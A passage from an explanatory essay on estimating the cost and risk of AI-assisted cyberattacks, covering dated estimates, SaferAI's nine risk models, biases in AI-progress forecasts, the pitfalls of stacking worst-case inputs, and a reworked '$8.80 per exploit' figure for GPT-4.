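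An estimate should give at least two costs, a low one for deciding when to strengthen defences and a higher one for judging whether attackers will consider the attack worthwhile. People may mistakenly quote the low one as the expected cost.

### Dates, triggers and backtests

An estimate is easier to update if it includes its date and the source of its prices. The 2015 projection for SHA-1 gave the type of Amazon machine, its spot price of 50 cents an hour and the month, so anyone could redo the calculation when prices changed. An estimate can also include an expiry date, after which readers should stop relying on it. If a threefold error is tolerable and costs fall five- to tenfold a year, the estimate should expire after six to eight months. However, nobody can enforce an expiry date, and old figures continue to circulate.

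A date alone also misses sudden changes, so analysts can name events that require a new calculation. For a hacking estimate, these might include a cheaper model passing the same test, a new attack technique or a change in a provider's safeguards. Analysts may miss some of these events because attackers can keep their advances secret. The spy program Flame, discovered in 2012, used a forged signature that depended on a secret attack on MD5, an older function of the same kind as SHA-1. Researchers had published a similar attack in 2008, using it to create a fake issuer of website certificates, so defenders had been warned, but they can't count on such a warning every time.

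Backtesting applies a forecasting method to past cases and compares the results with what happened. A backtest needs many cases to be convincing. Walker's method would have passed a backtest in 2017, even though its inputs were wrong by factors of nearly nine to more than 70.

### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has combined several of these tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents its models of nine kinds of attack. Each model estimates yearly damage using the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm it causes.

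SaferAI's method has six steps. Its researchers choose representative scenarios and divide each attack into stages, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They estimate the damage with little or no use of AI, then select indicators of AI ability, in this case scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimate how each input would change if AI reached a given score. Finally, simulations combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly damage. When a new model appears, an analyst can enter its test scores instead of questioning the experts again.

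Nine cybersecurity experts gave these estimates for one of the scenarios. They answered twice and discussed their disagreements in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about how much AI would help grew with the difficulty of the test tasks. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used language models instructed to act as experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

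The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts. But they often predicted smaller increases in quantities and were more certain of their answers, especially about very capable AI. They therefore estimated a lower total risk than the humans for that scenario.

AI's record on other forecasts gives only limited reassurance about this method. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else were true, among the remaining challenges. SaferAI's questions are of this kind. Using more simulated experts may not help. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a forecasting contest in which the ten best AI forecasters were statistically level with a team of human professionals, but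 a team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse.

SaferAI estimates that the AI systems of 2025 already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios it modeled. No single model input explains most of the increase, which suggests that AI helps with both the quantity and the quality of attacks. For now, SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to put probabilities on arguments for an AI system's safety often treat those arguments as independent when they may not be. The same problem can arise in a model of an attack. Suppose an attack has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete each stage 95% of the time, while the other half manage 65%. The average for each stage is still 80%,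 but 44% of attacks now succeed. SaferAI represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, which can include dependence between stages, but somebody has to estimate how strong that dependence is.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are at least easier to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, its makers know to review it. Smaller errors would be hard to detect because estimates of global cybercrime losses are so uncertain that even a doubling could go unnoticed. The estimate is also tied to scores on two tests, so it stops changing once AI can solve every task in both, even if AI keeps improving.

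### Whether forecasters expect too little

Risk analyses often depend on forecasts of AI progress, so a consistent bias in those forecasts would carry over into the risk estimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

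Todd's forecasts were among the more ambitious, but two were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, and AI reached 53% a year early. Results for his other three formal forecasts have stayed within his ranges so far, although he thinks his revenue forecast may prove too high.

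He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would continue at a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also compared gains in scores by percentage points when he should have compared them by ratio. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

The second mistake matters for cost estimates because doubling the success rate halves the cost per success, whether the rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. An improvement that looks negligible on a chart of test scores can therefore halve the cost of a successful attack.

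AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) suggests the opposite. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, four proved too optimistic. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately selects the loudest claims. But three of those four concerned AI's effects on work, such as replacing radiologists, whereas Todd's largest misses concerned test scores. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

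Forecasts about biology followed a similar pattern. AI passed the virology test years earlier than most forecasters expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory less than they predicted. This suggests correcting the inputs to a risk analysis separately. An analyst could assume that models will improve faster on tests without also assuming that the number of attackers or the harm they cause will grow faster.

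The size of the correction is harder to determine. Todd's questions are not independent evidence, since one acceleration in AI progress affected most of them. He also says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Speeding up a forecast that already allows for the faster trend would correct for it twice. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected within six months would have been a good forecast for six to 18 months.

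### When every scenario looks cheap

An analyst who has underestimated AI may be tempted to choose the value most favourable to the attacker for every input. Each value may be reasonable on its own, but they are very unlikely to all be correct at once.

Suppose an attack has a central cost estimate of $1,000, calculated by multiplying several independent inputs. Each input has a 90% range that runs from a third of its central value to three times that value. The table shows the estimated cost when the analyst sets every input to the end of its range that makes the attack cheapest.

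| Number of inputs | Every input at its cheap end | Cheap end of the simulated 90% range | Chance that every input is at least this favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12 | $111 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 6 | $1.37 | $68 | 1 in 64 million |

Adding detail makes the problem worse, because each new input brings another factor of three. An analysis with enough inputs can make almost any attack look affordable. Such an analysis can't help anyone decide which attacks to guard against first, and it may lead companies to restrict useful systems to prevent attacks that nobody can carry out.

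Stacked worst-case assumptions are still useful when they make a conclusion harder to reach, because they then strengthen it. If an attack is unaffordable even with every input in the attacker's favour, the analyst can reasonably rule it out on cost grounds. RAND applied this logic in reverse in its simulation of small misuse campaigns. It raised its upper estimates tenfold and found that a few old chips were still enough. An analyst who uses only low cost estimates to argue that an attack is cheap has shown very little, because those estimates make the conclusion easier to reach.

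### Rewriting "$8.80 per exploit"

The estimate of $8.80 per exploit from 2024 shows how these methods change a published figure. With the missing information added, it could read:

> **In early 2024, each successful exploit by GPT-4 cost about $9 in model charges (plausible range $6 to $27).** This estimate is for an agent that has a published description of the flaw and attacks a test copy of the software. It is based on five attempts at each of 15 flaws, at OpenAI's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. It includes failed attempts but excludes finding vulnerable targets, the operator's time, avoiding detection and everything after the break-in. It is due for recalculation by the end of 2024, or sooner if a cheaper model passes the same test.

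The range is a judgement, not a statistical interval. The lower end assumes a success rate of 60% instead of the measured 40%, which at $3.52 a run gives about $6 per success. The upper end uses the 13% success rate from a later test on 40 critical web vulnerabilities. The original researchers could not have known that result, but a sample of 15 flaws already justified a wide range. The expiry date marks when the estimate would be about three times too high if costs fall five- to tenfold a year. That date would have been about right, since by late 2024 the same run cost a quarter as much with GPT-4o.

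The exclusions matter more than the range to someone estimating what an attack on the open internet costs. The same research group's test on real websites implied a cost of about $210 per vulnerability found.

To update the figure, an analyst can start with the average number of tokens per run:

cost per success = (0.347 × input price + 0.0017 × output price) ÷ success rate

At GPT-5.6-sol's prices, the cost per success would be about $4.50 if the success rate were still 40%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would cost less per success than the original $8.80 if it succeeded just over 1% of the time. Neither figure can replace the old estimate until someone repeats the test with the model in question. Until then, the accurate description is "$8.80 with GPT-4 in early 2024; not retested".

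Most people who quote the estimate will leave out the details. *Agentic AI Security*, for example, reported the original finding only as a few dollars per vulnerability. The model, date and range therefore belong in the same sentence as the price, where they are hardest to leave out.
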